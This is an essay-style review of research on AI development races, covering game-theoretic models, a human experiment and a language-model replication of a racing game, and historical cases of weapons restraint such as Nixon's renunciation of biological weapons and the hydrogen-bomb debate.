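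States mostly take greater risks in more decisive races, where luck matters less to who wins. If luck largely determines the winner, a state gains little by cutting corners and is more careful. Decisiveness also affects whether it is dangerous for states to know each other's capabilities. In an example with an enmity of 0.9, this knowledge makes the race safer when decisiveness is below about 6 and more dangerous above that. States may learn that they are too far apart for cutting corners to help, or so close that it might decide the race. When the race is very decisive, the danger from close races outweighs the safety gained when states are far apart.

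Emery-Xu and colleagues think a race becomes more decisive as researchers learn what the technology requires. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of how much uranium-235 a bomb needed ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results on fission. By 1942, American officials could forecast fairly accurately when a bomb would be ready, and they spent heavily to build it. If AI follows the same pattern, openness about capabilities would become more dangerous as the race nears its end.

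The missile race, which Emery-Xu and colleagues use as an example, fits their model less well. In 1957 the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev claimed that factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and America built missiles quickly. Emery-Xu and colleagues attribute this buildup to secrecy, which is reasonable for the early years. But in 1961 the United States learned that it had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union only four. In the model, a state that knows it is so far ahead can relax, yet America had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965.

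In another version of the model, the loser's carelessness can cause a disaster too. Each state then controls only part of the shared risk but still gets the full benefit of its own speed. If neither state knows its capability, both contribute equally to safety and enmity is at its maximum, they may choose only half as much safety as they would if only the winner could cause a disaster. This version is probably closer to the case of pathogens, which can escape from any country's laboratory.

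### When a close race is safer

A close race is not always the most dangerous. In the 2022 draft by Stafford and colleagues, two states can wait before using a technology while they gain technical knowledge. Knowledge has three levels, and each period a state has some chance of moving up a level. A state can use the most powerful version it knows how to build or, at higher levels, a weaker version that it understands better. At the top level, it can use the technology safely. A disaster reduces each state's payoff by 1, while losing the race reduces a state's payoff by its enmity, a number between 0 and 1.

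A state that is behind can wait or gamble on crude technology. In one example, a laggard that uses the best technology it has runs an 11% chance of causing a disaster. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance with a 1% chance of disaster. When enmity is high and the crude version has a fair chance of winning, the laggard gambles, so the world is safer once it has caught up. When enmity is lower, or the crude version would probably fail, the laggard waits. Catching up then makes the race more dangerous, because both states start using the technology.

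Stafford and colleagues compare the laggard to a runner near the end of a race. The runner most tempted to cheat is somewhat behind, since one who is level with the leader can hope to win honestly and one who is far behind gives up. Armstrong and colleagues found the opposite for teams that know one another's capabilities, partly because greater capability in their model does not make the technology safer, whereas in Stafford and colleagues' model a state that learns more can get the same performance at less risk.

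This complicates the case for staying ahead. A lead could be large enough to frustrate China but too small to make it give up, and if enmity was high, China might then take more risks than in a close race. Neither supporters nor opponents of chip controls can say with confidence whether a lead of one or two years would be in that range. Stafford and colleagues would first try to reduce enmity, which never raises the danger in their model, rather than adjust the gap. In a companion paper, *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model a pact in which the leader shares other discoveries with a laggard that gives up the dangerous technology.

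Safety research can also backfire in the model of Stafford and colleagues. In an example with an enmity of 0.3, both states hold back their most powerful versions of the technology when each use carries more than about a 20% chance of disaster. If the chance is below about 17%, they use those versions at every stage. A discovery that lowered the danger of each use from 21% to 16% would therefore increase the danger of the whole race. Further improvements would make the race safer again, because the states would already be taking the largest risks they could. When enmity is high, states are more likely to be reckless already, so safety improvements are more likely to help.

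### Competing laboratories

Companies race too, even within one country. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that compete for commercial leadership while sharing the danger of losing control. It studies the period from when AI can automate the engineering work in AI research to when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, this period lasts 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe if the laboratories race, and 69 months with about a 4% chance if they follow the common rule that serves them best as a group.

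These results are not forecasts, because Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project and set the strength of competition so that each laboratory would put half its computing power into making AI more capable. The common rule is also much stricter than an ordinary slowdown. By Gan's formula, a laboratory that takes 69 months uses less than 0.1% of its computing power for research on making AI more capable, and most of its progress comes from growth in its total computing power. Halving the share from 50% to 25% adds only about four months.

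Gan estimates how much of the extra danger comes from competition for the prize and how much from each laboratory bearing only part of the harm it risks. Averaging two methods of calculation, Gan attributes 65% of the difference between racing and the common rule to competition. This assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. If the chance is 25%, competition accounts for 44%.

The model is more useful for comparing remedies. Requiring every laboratory to spend a quarter of its computing power on safety lowers the chance of catastrophe only from 75% to 54% if the laboratories keep racing. If one laboratory slows down alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less, so this helps much less than a common rule. Even this partial response depends on how the laboratories value winning. In September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on safety audits, but Gan expects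 the race to continue at the same speed because the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI.

Gan also finds that complete openness could end the race. If every laboratory immediately published everything it learned about making AI more capable, none could get ahead, and each would slow to the common pace. This is consistent with the warnings about openness from Armstrong and colleagues. Knowing that a rival is close behind can make a developer hurry, but it gains nothing by hurrying if the rival immediately gets the same discoveries. Real companies, however, publish late and keep some findings secret, and foreign rivals can use what they publish.

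### How people behaved in an artificial race

Almost all of this work was theoretical until recently. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) tested how people behave when they can move faster by taking risks. They recruited 471 people on Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Many ran out of time or failed a test on the rules, leaving 338 in the main analysis.

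Each person played a company racing against one other company. In every round, each company chose safe or unsafe development without seeing the other's choice. A safe choice moved a company forward 1 step and an unsafe choice 1.5 steps. Each company earned 1 point if both chose safe and 2 points if both chose unsafe. If only one chose unsafe, it earned 2.4 points and the other earned 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last, giving an average of nine rounds. The company ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied companies shared the prize.

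Unsafe choices also raised the chance of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only a player who won or tied for first place could suffer one. A player who always chose unsafe had a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a setback, depending on the group. A player who chose unsafe in a third of the rounds faced a third of that risk. A winner's setback did not harm the other player.

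The table shows the average earnings the rules imply for a nine-round game and how often people chose the unsafe option from the second round on.

| Maximum chance of a setback | Earnings if both always choose safe | Earnings if both always choose unsafe | Unsafe choices in the experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 points | 61 points | 64% |
| 60% | 59 points | 27 points | 56% |
| 90% | 59 points | 7 points | 56% |

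When the maximum was 10%, two players who always chose unsafe did slightly better than two who always chose safe, so the choices in that group are poor evidence that competition drives people to hurt themselves. The groups with maximums of 60% and 90% are more informative. In those groups, two players who always chose unsafe ended up much worse off than two who always chose safe, yet people still chose unsafe more than half the time.

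Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han registered predictions that people would act more safely when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%, and that people's general willingness to gamble would affect their choices. The results supported neither prediction. The researchers added the 10% group later.

The game's rules may explain why raising the maximum risk of a setback from 60% to 90% made so little difference. Against a rival who always chose safe, one unsafe choice in nine rounds was enough to win, and even in the 90% group it carried only a 10% chance of a setback. A player who made that one choice could expect about 99 points, compared with 59 if both players always chose safe. In every group, players could therefore gain a lot from one unsafe choice, as long as the other player stayed safe.

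After their predictions failed, Fernández Domingos and Han looked for other patterns and found that the rival's previous choice had the clearest effect. If a player had just chosen safe and had an otherwise even chance of choosing either option next, an unsafe choice by the rival raised the player's chance of choosing unsafe from 50% to about 65%. This fits the common fear that one reckless developer will make others reckless.

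People also tended to choose unsafe more often when they were behind, but the evidence for this is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen safe, each step by which a player trailed raised the odds of choosing unsafe by about a third. If position made no difference, an effect that large would appear by chance about 5% of the time, or 11% when the analysis left out each player's opening choice. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those ahead were, if anything, more likely to choose it again. Researchers should repeat the experiment with the effect of falling behind as the main prediction before anyone relies on this result.

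### How language models played the same game

The following month, Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (*Humans Are More Diverse*, 2026) gave the same game to seven language models, with safe choices again worth 1.0 step and unsafe ones 1.5. They recorded 60 sets of choices from each model and compared the first five rounds with the human results.

| Player | Unsafe choices in the first five rounds |
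|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| People | 56% |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 73% |
| Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite | 83% |

The seventh model, Gemini-3.5-Flash-Lite, fell between the other two Gemini models. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to the human average but did not play like a person. The rival's last choice was by far the best predictor of what people did next, but one of the worst predictors of what GPT-5.4-nano did next. For most models, runs also differed from one another far less than people did.

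It is unclear how well language models understand the game. Pham and colleagues found that a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, recalled the rules 97% of the time, but correctly updated the state of the race only 22% of the time and correctly calculated expected earnings only 17%. They also replaced the words "safe" and "unsafe" with the letters P and Q. The story around the game affected the choices when P meant safe but not when Q did, though the rules were identical. The larger models may well understand the game better, but their choices alone can't show that.

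Telling a model to act as an executive with the greatest appetite for risk, rather than the least, raised its rate of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. A researcher can therefore make many of these models look cautious or reckless by changing a sentence in the prompt. The human players had chosen among real gambles before the race, and their willingness to gamble was almost unrelated to how they played.

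The models did not consistently take more risks when behind. In races with three to five players, GPT-5-nano chose the unsafe option 20% of the time when leading and 33% when last. When the prompt gave it a large appetite for risk, the pattern reversed, to 63% when leading and 50% when last. Leading may not have caused the greater risk-taking, because unsafe choices move a player forward, so players who make them often are more likely to be leading. This also makes the human results on falling behind harder to interpret.

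### When a pause serves a country's own interest

In all these games, a player who plays safe still moves forward. In a May 2026 model by Roussel and colleagues, two states instead choose between racing to superintelligence and pausing until they can build it safely. A state that races and wins has a 15% chance of losing control, a risk that pausing removes. A safe victory is worth 1. In the harshest version of the model, coming second to a safe rival is worth 0, and loss of control gives both states a payoff of −C.

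Suppose the two states are equally capable and a small lead matters a great deal. If both pause, each has a 50% chance of winning. If only one races, its chance of winning rises to about 82%. If its rival pauses, a state does better to pause too once losing control is more than about 1.6 times as bad as a safe victory is good (C above 1.6). If the rival races, pausing is better only once C is above about 8.9.

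The second threshold is so much higher because a state that pauses alone prevents few disasters. If both states race, the chance of losing control is 15%. If one pauses, that chance falls by less than three percentage points, to about 12%, because the rival will probably win and is just as careless as before. The pausing state's own chance of a safe victory falls from 42.5% to about 18%.

The thresholds differ when one state is well ahead. The table compares equal states with a case in which the leader would win 88% of the time, whether both states race or both pause.

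| Stable outcome | Equal states | One state well ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Both race | C below 1.6 | C below 1.4 |
| Both race or both pause, depending on trust | C from 1.6 to 8.9 | Does not occur |
| Leader pauses while laggard races | Does not occur | C from 1.4 to 3.6 |
| Both pause | C above 8.9 | C above 3.6 |

A leader that is likely to win even if it pauses has little reason to accept a 15% risk. This partly supports Amodei's view that a lead makes caution possible. But a rival may use the pause to catch up unless it also fears losing control.

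Luck makes pausing easier to justify. If luck makes a lead count for half as much, the thresholds for equal states fall from 1.6 and 8.9 to about 0.8 and 2.2. But a government that considers defeat as bad as extinction has a C of zero and would race in every case in the table. Whether a pause is in a country's interest therefore depends on how its leaders compare defeat with extinction, which the model cannot determine.

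Roussel and colleagues based the 15% on surveys of AI researchers, whose answers varied widely. They also assumed that pausing removes all the danger, which makes a pause look better than it may be. In their model, though, a racing state that wins has the same 15% chance of losing control whether or not its rival also raced. If the second state's hurry made the first more careless, or if both built superintelligence and could lose control of it, a pause by one state would prevent more harm and the 8.9 threshold would fall.

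They think a pause is becoming more likely because people increasingly recognise the danger, and they cite open letters, opinion polls and the safety institutes that governments created in 2023 and 2024. These are fairly good evidence of growing concern, but weak evidence that the leaders who would order a pause consider loss of control several times worse than defeat.

In the model, each state decides only once. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) instead considers two firms that can change speed at any time. If the danger is low, racing is stable but lasting joint restraint is not. If it is intermediate, both are stable, so firms facing the same risk could end up either racing or holding back. Faster progress in safety research makes restraint easier to sustain, presumably because each firm has less time to wait.

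In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms facing a high risk of disaster prefer to stop only if their rivals stop too. If they can't properly observe whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition, each holding out in the hope that the other will stop first. Hiding whether a developer has stopped therefore makes it harder for a rival to stop, although hiding how capable the developer is may keep a close rival from panicking.

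### How far the results apply to countries

Most of these models treat a country as a single decision-maker with fixed aims. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidential elections come every four years, so leaders may favour policies that help them before the next vote over those that serve the country in the long run. A government also has to deal with companies that are racing one another. In Gan's model, competition between laboratories is enough to produce a dangerous race without a foreign rival, and a model with only America and China would leave this out.

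The conclusion that racing is inevitable may also come from assuming that the rivals are identical. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the United States and China as equal players that learn about safety at the same rate. But the United States has far more computing power, and the two countries may learn at different rates. In Roussel and colleagues' model, equal states are certain to pause only if C is above 8.9, but a leader and a laggard both pause once it is above 3.6.

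In the models, a disaster harms every player, but in the experiment with people and its repetition with language models, a setback hurts only the player who wins or ties. A reckless rival can take the prize and some of a player's earnings, but its setback hurts no one else. These experiments therefore leave out accidents abroad that could harm a country that abstains. Shared harm might make people more careful, because they would be risking other people's earnings as well as their own. It might also make them hurry, to keep a reckless rival from winning.

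Stafford and colleagues found that their main results still held when a disaster mainly harmed the state that caused it. Their example is the US military's rapid shift from biplanes to jets during the Second World War, when aviation accidents on American soil killed more than 15,000 people. So the experiments may still help show whether competition leads players to take risks, even if they can't show how players respond to danger from abroad.

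The volunteers had little in common with governments. They played for a £2 prize in a session of about 20 minutes, against a stranger they could not talk to. National leaders have advisers, can negotiate, and may have to answer to the public for a disaster. Some of these differences would probably make leaders more careful, but leaders also have more to lose by coming second. The language models' choices are even weaker evidence because they depended heavily on the wording of the prompt.

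Neither experiment let players stop racing. A better one would let experienced officials play over several days, negotiate with their rivals and leave the race. It would also make a disaster harm everyone, including those who had left.

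## What happened when states held back, or did not

No experiment can show how a real government reacts when its rival gives up a weapon, but one historical case comes fairly close to a test. In November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, whether or not the Soviet Union did the same. Two years later, the Soviet leadership secretly approved a huge expansion of its own programme.

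Two nuclear cases test other parts of the argument for building. In 1949 and 1950, Americans debated what the United States would lose by letting the Soviet Union build a hydrogen bomb first. The United States had begun its wartime atomic project partly because it feared a German bomb, but Germany was hardly trying to build one.

### Why Nixon gave up biological weapons

The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943. Nixon renounced their use in any form, even in retaliation for a biological attack. He limited American research to defensive work such as immunisation and asked the Defense Department how to dispose of its stocks. According to the State Department's *National Security Decision Memorandum 35*, the country still kept chemical weapons to deter chemical attacks and to retaliate if deterrence failed.

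Officials said that biological weapons had little military use. Germs take days to make anyone ill, depend on the weather and can infect the side that uses them, and the United States could already threaten an attacker with nuclear weapons. But Jonathan Tucker, a specialist on biological weapons, noted in Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* that secret American field trials had shown the weapons could kill on a huge scale. Tucker thought Nixon was partly trying to persuade poorer countries that a "poor man's atomic bomb" was not worth having. Criticism of American herbicide use in Vietnam probably influenced the decision too. Although the weapons worked, they added little for a country with thousands of nuclear warheads, so the United States gave up less than a country without nuclear weapons would have.

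The Army destroyed its stocks by 1972, with American and foreign reporters watching. Britain, which had quietly ended its own programme, had already proposed a treaty to ban the weapons. In *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, Leitenberg (2014) recounts that Moscow opposed the idea at first, changed its position in 1971 and then negotiated with Washington a final text that left out the on-site inspections in the British draft. Governments signed the Biological Weapons Convention in April 1972, and it took effect in March 1975.

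### The secret Soviet expansion

Leitenberg dates the Soviet decision to expand its biological weapons programme to the end of 1971, just over three months before the signing. The programme began in 1928 but had been doing badly. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) reports that Igor Domaradskij, one of the programme's scientists, said it was achieving so little by the late 1960s that military commanders considered closing it. Some officers thought nuclear weapons had made it unnecessary, which was close to the American reasoning.

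Zilinskas credits two men with rescuing the programme. Yuri Ovchinnikov was a biochemist who advised the Politburo and had impressed the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev. Soviet biology was far behind because Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected modern genetics. Ovchinnikov thought weapons were the quickest way to get the money to catch up. In a story that may be apocryphal, he said that the Party would pay nothing for ten new drugs, "but offer one weapon and you'll get full support". Yefim Smirnov, the general in charge of the programme, needed an answer to the officers who saw no use for it. Both men could argue that the American military would probably use genetic engineering to make new pathogens.

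In this case, the rival built regardless of what the home country did, but largely because scientists and generals inside the Soviet system wanted money and influence. A model in which a single government weighs the prize against the danger leaves out such motives.

Much of the work went to Biopreparat, an organisation that presented itself as civilian. Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 facilities in all, including laboratories under the defence, agriculture and health ministries, as well as a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. Estimates of the workforce are less certain. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, reports that Ken Alibek, a former deputy director of Biopreparat who defected in 1992, put it at about 70,000. About 40,000 of them worked for Biopreparat, including some 9,000 scientists and engineers. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a review in Strategic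 Studies Quarterly, gives 65,000, a figure from Leitenberg and Zilinskas's 2012 history.

These totals include support staff, and many employees may not have known that they were working on weapons. Managers told some that their institute did civilian work and others that it did defensive research. Leitenberg noted in slides for a 2013 book talk at the University of Maryland that only 30 of the 4,200 employees at Vector, a virus institute, had clearance to know about offensive work. Domaradskij, however, thought any adult would have guessed that the work involved weapons.

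Alibek's account is unreliable on some points. He described work on arming long-range missiles with germs, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union ever had such a weapon. The Russian archives remain closed, so outsiders cannot check the totals.

By 1990 the Soviet military had tested 13 biological agents and ways of delivering them. Seven or eight standby factories could have begun producing thousands of tons within a year of receiving an order. Soviet scientists had also engineered pathogens to resist antibiotics and evade vaccines, but according to Leitenberg the stockpiles still held only older, unmodified strains.

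### Sverdlovsk and the defectors

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them over parts of the city and six villages. At least 66 people died. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat and sent officials abroad to defend that story as late as 1988. When the Carter and Reagan administrations asked about the outbreak, the Soviet foreign ministry replied that they were harming the Biological Weapons Convention.

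The deaths were all in or near Sverdlovsk, since anthrax rarely passes from one person to another. Another accident released smallpox, which is contagious and could have spread much further. During an open-air weapons test in the Aral Sea, which Zilinskas dates to 1972, the virus drifted to a research ship and infected a scientist. The ship returned to the port of Aralsk, where the disease spread and several people died. The United States stopped routine vaccination against smallpox in 1972.

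A country that gives up a weapon is still exposed to accidents like these. But an American stock of biological weapons would not have made either accident less likely or less deadly. Vaccines and early warning could have limited the harm, and Nixon's policy allowed research on both.

Western governments learned the scale of the programme mainly from people who left it. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed one of Biopreparat's main institutes, defected to Britain in 1989. The Federation of American Scientists reports that he revealed an effort ten times larger than American or British intelligence had estimated. The two governments confronted Moscow in the spring of 1990. Alibek took a draft of the Soviet reply to Viktor Karpov, a deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

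Soviet papers published by the National Security Archive show that the foreign and defence ministers knew the country was concealing its biological weapons programme. The papers include a May 1990 memo on the weapons to Mikhail Gorbachev from Lev Zaikov, the Politburo member responsible for military industry. Gorbachev still denied the programme to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher. Boris Yeltsin admitted in 1992 that the programme existed and decreed its end, but as of 2014 three military laboratories were still closed to foreigners.

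### What Moscow believed about the American programme

Soviet leaders were playing a prisoner's dilemma if they expanded their programme knowing that the United States had stopped its own. If they thought the United States was cheating, the game may have been a stag hunt that failed for lack of trust. American intelligence had given them reason to suspect cheating. From about 1965, the FBI and the Army fed Moscow false information about American chemical and biological research, partly through Dmitri Polyakov, a Soviet military intelligence officer who secretly worked for the Americans. After Nixon's announcement, the FBI and the Army added the claim that the United States was secretly continuing an offensive biological programme.

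The National Security Council and the CIA did not find out until 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year. The messages had therefore been reaching Moscow while it was deciding whether to expand. In *Polyakov's Run*, the former intelligence analyst Raymond Garthoff (2000) asked whether the Americans had been "a little too clever".

Whether the deception made any difference is disputed. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* summarises the 2012 book by Leitenberg and Zilinskas, who called the deception "a horrendous mistake" that may have strengthened an existing Soviet belief. The Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes them as writing that it may have led to a massive expansion of work on anthrax.

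Two years later, Leitenberg concluded that the deception had not affected the decision to violate the convention. The Central Committee documents he had seen never mentioned it, and neither did the former officials and scientists he interviewed. Soviet intelligence never found a possible site for the supposed American programme. But those documents date from 1986 to 1992, about 15 years after the decision, and the papers from 1971 remain secret. The intelligence officers who received the messages also had no reason to tell laboratory scientists about them.

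Other signs suggest that Moscow either distrusted Nixon or found it useful to say so. KGB officers told weapons scientists that the United States was still making biological weapons, but showed them no evidence. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officials must have known the American programme was over, but may not have passed this on, because they often exaggerated American strength to win money for the military. As late as 1990, Zaikov told Gorbachev that the Americans had a programme too.

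Moscow would probably have expanded its programme even without the false messages. Ovchinnikov's argument was about what the Americans might do with genetic engineering, and destroying old weapons could not rule that out. Still, this was not a clean test of abstention, because the United States said in public that it had stopped and arranged for Soviet spies to hear that it had not. Intelligence services often trust secrets they think they have stolen more than official announcements.

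An earlier episode suggests that American weapons work encouraged the Soviet programme. Zilinskas quotes Garthoff's account of a secret decree from August 1967, in which the Soviet leadership reviewed what it saw as a successful American programme and ordered preparations to match it. Garthoff found a reference to the decree in an archive index but could not obtain the decree itself.

The Politburo planned to destroy its stockpiles in 1986, long after Nixon's example, but kept the advanced research going. According to the University of Maryland slides, it made this plan because a treaty on chemical weapons was likely to bring foreign inspectors into Soviet plants.

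### Whether the United States was worse off

The known Soviet biological weapons were spray tanks for medium bombers and small bombs dropped from aircraft. Leitenberg points out that neither could reach the continental United States, apart from Alaska, so the likely targets were China, Europe and NATO forces there. America's allies were therefore in more danger than America, although its promise to defend them with nuclear weapons also applied to biological attacks.

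Keeping the American biological weapons would probably have achieved little. They had not stopped the Soviet Union from having a programme before 1969, and American research had helped that programme. Nearly every line of Soviet research after 1972 followed one visible in the earlier American work. Soviet engineers also appear to have copied a small bomb from designs that the Pentagon had carelessly published. A continuing American programme would have given Smirnov a real threat to point to, and perhaps given Soviet engineers more designs to copy.

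Keeping its biological weapons might have helped the United States more if nuclear threats were not believable against a limited biological attack. A Soviet commander could have used a disease that disabled an airfield's defenders without killing many of them, and bet that Washington would not start a nuclear war over it. An American biological arsenal would have allowed a smaller reply, but so would the chemical and conventional weapons it kept.

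The greatest danger was a full-scale war. Zilinskas suggests that Soviet planners may have thought of spreading contagious diseases among the survivors of a nuclear exchange. American biological weapons could not have protected those survivors. Zilinskas also judges that NATO countries were poorly prepared for attacks on their livestock and crops. The convention allows defensive work, so they could have prepared better while still renouncing biological weapons, but governments that believe a treaty is working may be slow to pay for protection against cheating.

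The United States therefore lost little by holding back, although nobody knows how it would have fared in a war. Holding back also helped it diplomatically. After Pasechnik defected, Washington and London could demand that Moscow end a programme it had promised not to have. That demand would have been far less persuasive if all three countries had still been making such weapons.

### The hydrogen bomb

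The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Edward Teller and others wanted to respond with a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which might be 1,000 times as powerful as the bombs dropped on Japan. The US Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Robert Oppenheimer, whether this was wise. York (1975), a physicist and the first director of the Livermore weapons laboratory, quotes at length from their report in *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*. The government had kept the report secret until 1974.

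The eight advisers who attended thought a determined effort had a better than even chance of producing the bomb within five years, but they unanimously opposed an all-out effort. Six, including Oppenheimer, favoured an unconditional promise not to build it, which would have been abstention. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted the president to declare the weapon wrong and invite other nations to join a pledge, which was closer to conditional restraint. Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could probably detect another country's test even without inspections.

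The advisers did not count on Stalin to hold back too. The six wrote that American work on the hydrogen bomb would not deter the Soviet Union from building one, and that if the Soviet Union used one, the large American stock of atomic bombs could do comparable damage in return. The advisers also wanted more atomic bombs, including types for the battlefield. Like Nixon later, they were willing to give up one weapon because the country could rely on another.

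President Truman rejected their advice in January 1950, and in March, according to The New York Review of Books, he secretly ordered an all-out effort to build the hydrogen bomb. According to the blog Arms Control Wonk (2011), Truman made this choice because he doubted that Stalin would show similar restraint. The blog quotes the chemist Harold Urey, who reluctantly supported the bomb because he thought that to lose the arms race deliberately would be "to lose our liberties".

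The United States tested its first true hydrogen bomb, called Mike, in November 1952. It released as much energy as 10 million tons of TNT, or 10 megatons, but weighed more than 50 tons. A version that aircraft could carry followed in March 1954. The Soviet Union tested a bomb that got part of its energy from fusion in August 1953, but it was less powerful than the largest American atomic bomb. The Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

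#### What waiting would have cost

York asked what would have happened if Truman had accepted the advice and the Soviet Union had gone ahead anyway. In his reconstruction, the Soviet test of August 1953 sets off an American crash programme. The real programme took 33 months from Truman's decision to the Mike test, so the same pace from August 1953 would have led to a comparable American test in the spring of 1956. Better computers and experience from related research might have saved several months.

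York also expected that without Mike, Soviet scientists would probably have needed some extra years to build their bomb. Mike had shown them that a far larger explosion was possible, and its fallout may have contained clues to the design. In his worst plausible case, York assumes no such delay.

| First true hydrogen bomb test | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
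| York's most probable alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| York's worst plausible alternative | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the United States and the Soviet Union would have got the hydrogen bomb at about the same time, and the United States would have had far more atomic bombs. *What If Truman Hadn't Ordered the H-bomb Crash Program?* (Wellerstein 2012) gives the 1955 totals as 3,057 American and 200 Soviet. The largest American atomic bomb yielded half a megaton. A 10-megaton hydrogen bomb is 20 times as powerful but devastates only about seven times the area, because the area a blast destroys grows roughly with the two-thirds power of its yield.

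Later evidence about Soviet work supports Truman's view of Stalin. The New York Review of Books reports no sign that Stalin or his scientists hesitated. Andrei Sakharov, who began working on the Soviet bomb in 1948, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin would have taken American restraint for a trick or a sign of weakness. York's argument is consistent with this evidence, because both of his alternatives assume that the Soviet Union keeps working on the bomb. He hoped that a delay would leave the decision to Eisenhower and Khrushchev, who cared more about arms control, but he thought their chance of preventing the bomb was much less than even.

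The dates in the table are more open to challenge. The alternative York considered most probable assumes that Soviet scientists needed the example of the Mike test. But the Soviets later claimed they had bungled the analysis of its fallout, and historians still dispute when and how they found the right design. If they would have found it just as fast on their own, York's worst case becomes the likely one.

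The Americans might also have been slower than York assumed. Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found the key to the design in 1951, while Teller was helping to prepare a test the government had planned in response to the first Soviet atomic bomb. Wellerstein asks whether they would have found it without Truman's crash programme. If not, the Soviet Union might have been the only country with hydrogen bombs for a year or more.

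York and Wellerstein both think American atomic bombs would have deterred a Soviet attack even then, and that seems right. It is less clear that they would have prevented Soviet pressure in a crisis over Berlin, where leaders' beliefs about the balance of power might have mattered more than the number of cities each side could destroy. Building the hydrogen bomb reduced that risk for about three years, until the Soviet Union had one too.

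### The bomb Germany was not building

The fear of a German atomic bomb was reasonable at first. German chemists had discovered fission in 1938. According to HistoryNet, Germany began its uranium research two years before the Americans, and after an Allied raid it quickly repaired a Norwegian plant that made heavy water, which some reactors use.

In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton warned that Germany might drop atomic bombs in 1943, a year before the first American ones were due. In *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, Wellerstein (2015) points out that Compton had no intelligence about German progress. He assumed that German scientists knew what the Americans knew and might have started sooner. The warning was sincere, but it also supported his request to speed up the American work.

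German scientists knew about as much as the Americans, but in 1942, just as the United States moved from research to production, Germany decided that an atomic bomb would take more effort than it could spare during the war. Its experts also thought the Americans were extremely unlikely to succeed. They continued with fairly small-scale research on reactors.

The Allies were slow to learn that Germany was not close to building an atomic bomb. By the end of 1943, British intelligence had concluded that the German programme was making no real progress, because Werner Heisenberg, its best-known physicist, was easy to track and there was no sign of the necessary factories. General Leslie Groves, who ran the American project, agreed in January 1944 that a German bomb was unlikely, but refused to treat the question as settled. In February, Secretary of War Henry Stimson told members of Congress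 that the country was probably in a race, but by June he was describing the race in the past tense.

Groves had also set up the Alsos mission, a team of scientists and intelligence officers who followed Allied troops across Europe in search of German nuclear work. In November 1944 its scientific head, Samuel Goudsmit, found papers in Strasbourg showing that Germany had no bomb and was far behind even on reactors. The U.S. Army's *Alsos Mission seizes French government arsenal, September 1944* quotes Goudsmit's later remark that the discovery came eight months before the first American test. Groves was not fully convinced until the Allies captured the German scientists and their materials in the spring of 1945.

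By then the American project's purpose had changed. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American wartime science, had told President Roosevelt in 1943 that its emphasis would shift if the target was Japan instead of Germany. Japan was not close to having an atomic bomb, so using one there could not deter a nuclear attack. But the United States was still at war with Japan, had built enormous factories for the bomb and expected to have a usable weapon soon. Wellerstein adds that Groves could use the remaining uncertainty about Germany to justify nearly anything. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who had joined the project because of the German threat, was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos when that threat faded.

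Starting the Manhattan Project was reasonable given the evidence in 1942. If the fear of a German bomb proved wrong, the United States would have wasted money, but doing nothing might have left Hitler as the only leader with an atomic bomb. But a government that starts a programme because of a rival needs to decide in advance what evidence would make it stop. The Americans never did, and by the time the German threat had gone, they had other reasons to continue.

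### The cases compared

The Americans feared a German project that barely existed, and later missed about nine-tenths of a Soviet one. Their fear of the Germans was greatest when they had almost no intelligence and judged the Germans by what the Americans themselves knew.

Only the biological weapons case shows how a rival responded when a state actually held back, and the false messages make even that case hard to interpret. It also provides little evidence about countries without a strong deterrent, since Nixon could rely on nuclear weapons, as Oppenheimer's committee had proposed to do. Anyone who expects superintelligence to defeat nuclear deterrence cannot assume that holding back would carry as little risk.

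| Case | Was the rival building? | Did restraint change its conduct? | Did the abstainer suffer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons after 1969 | Yes, on a huge scale | No. Moscow expanded its programme, though it may have doubted that the Americans had stopped | Little, as far as anyone can tell. Its allies were more exposed |
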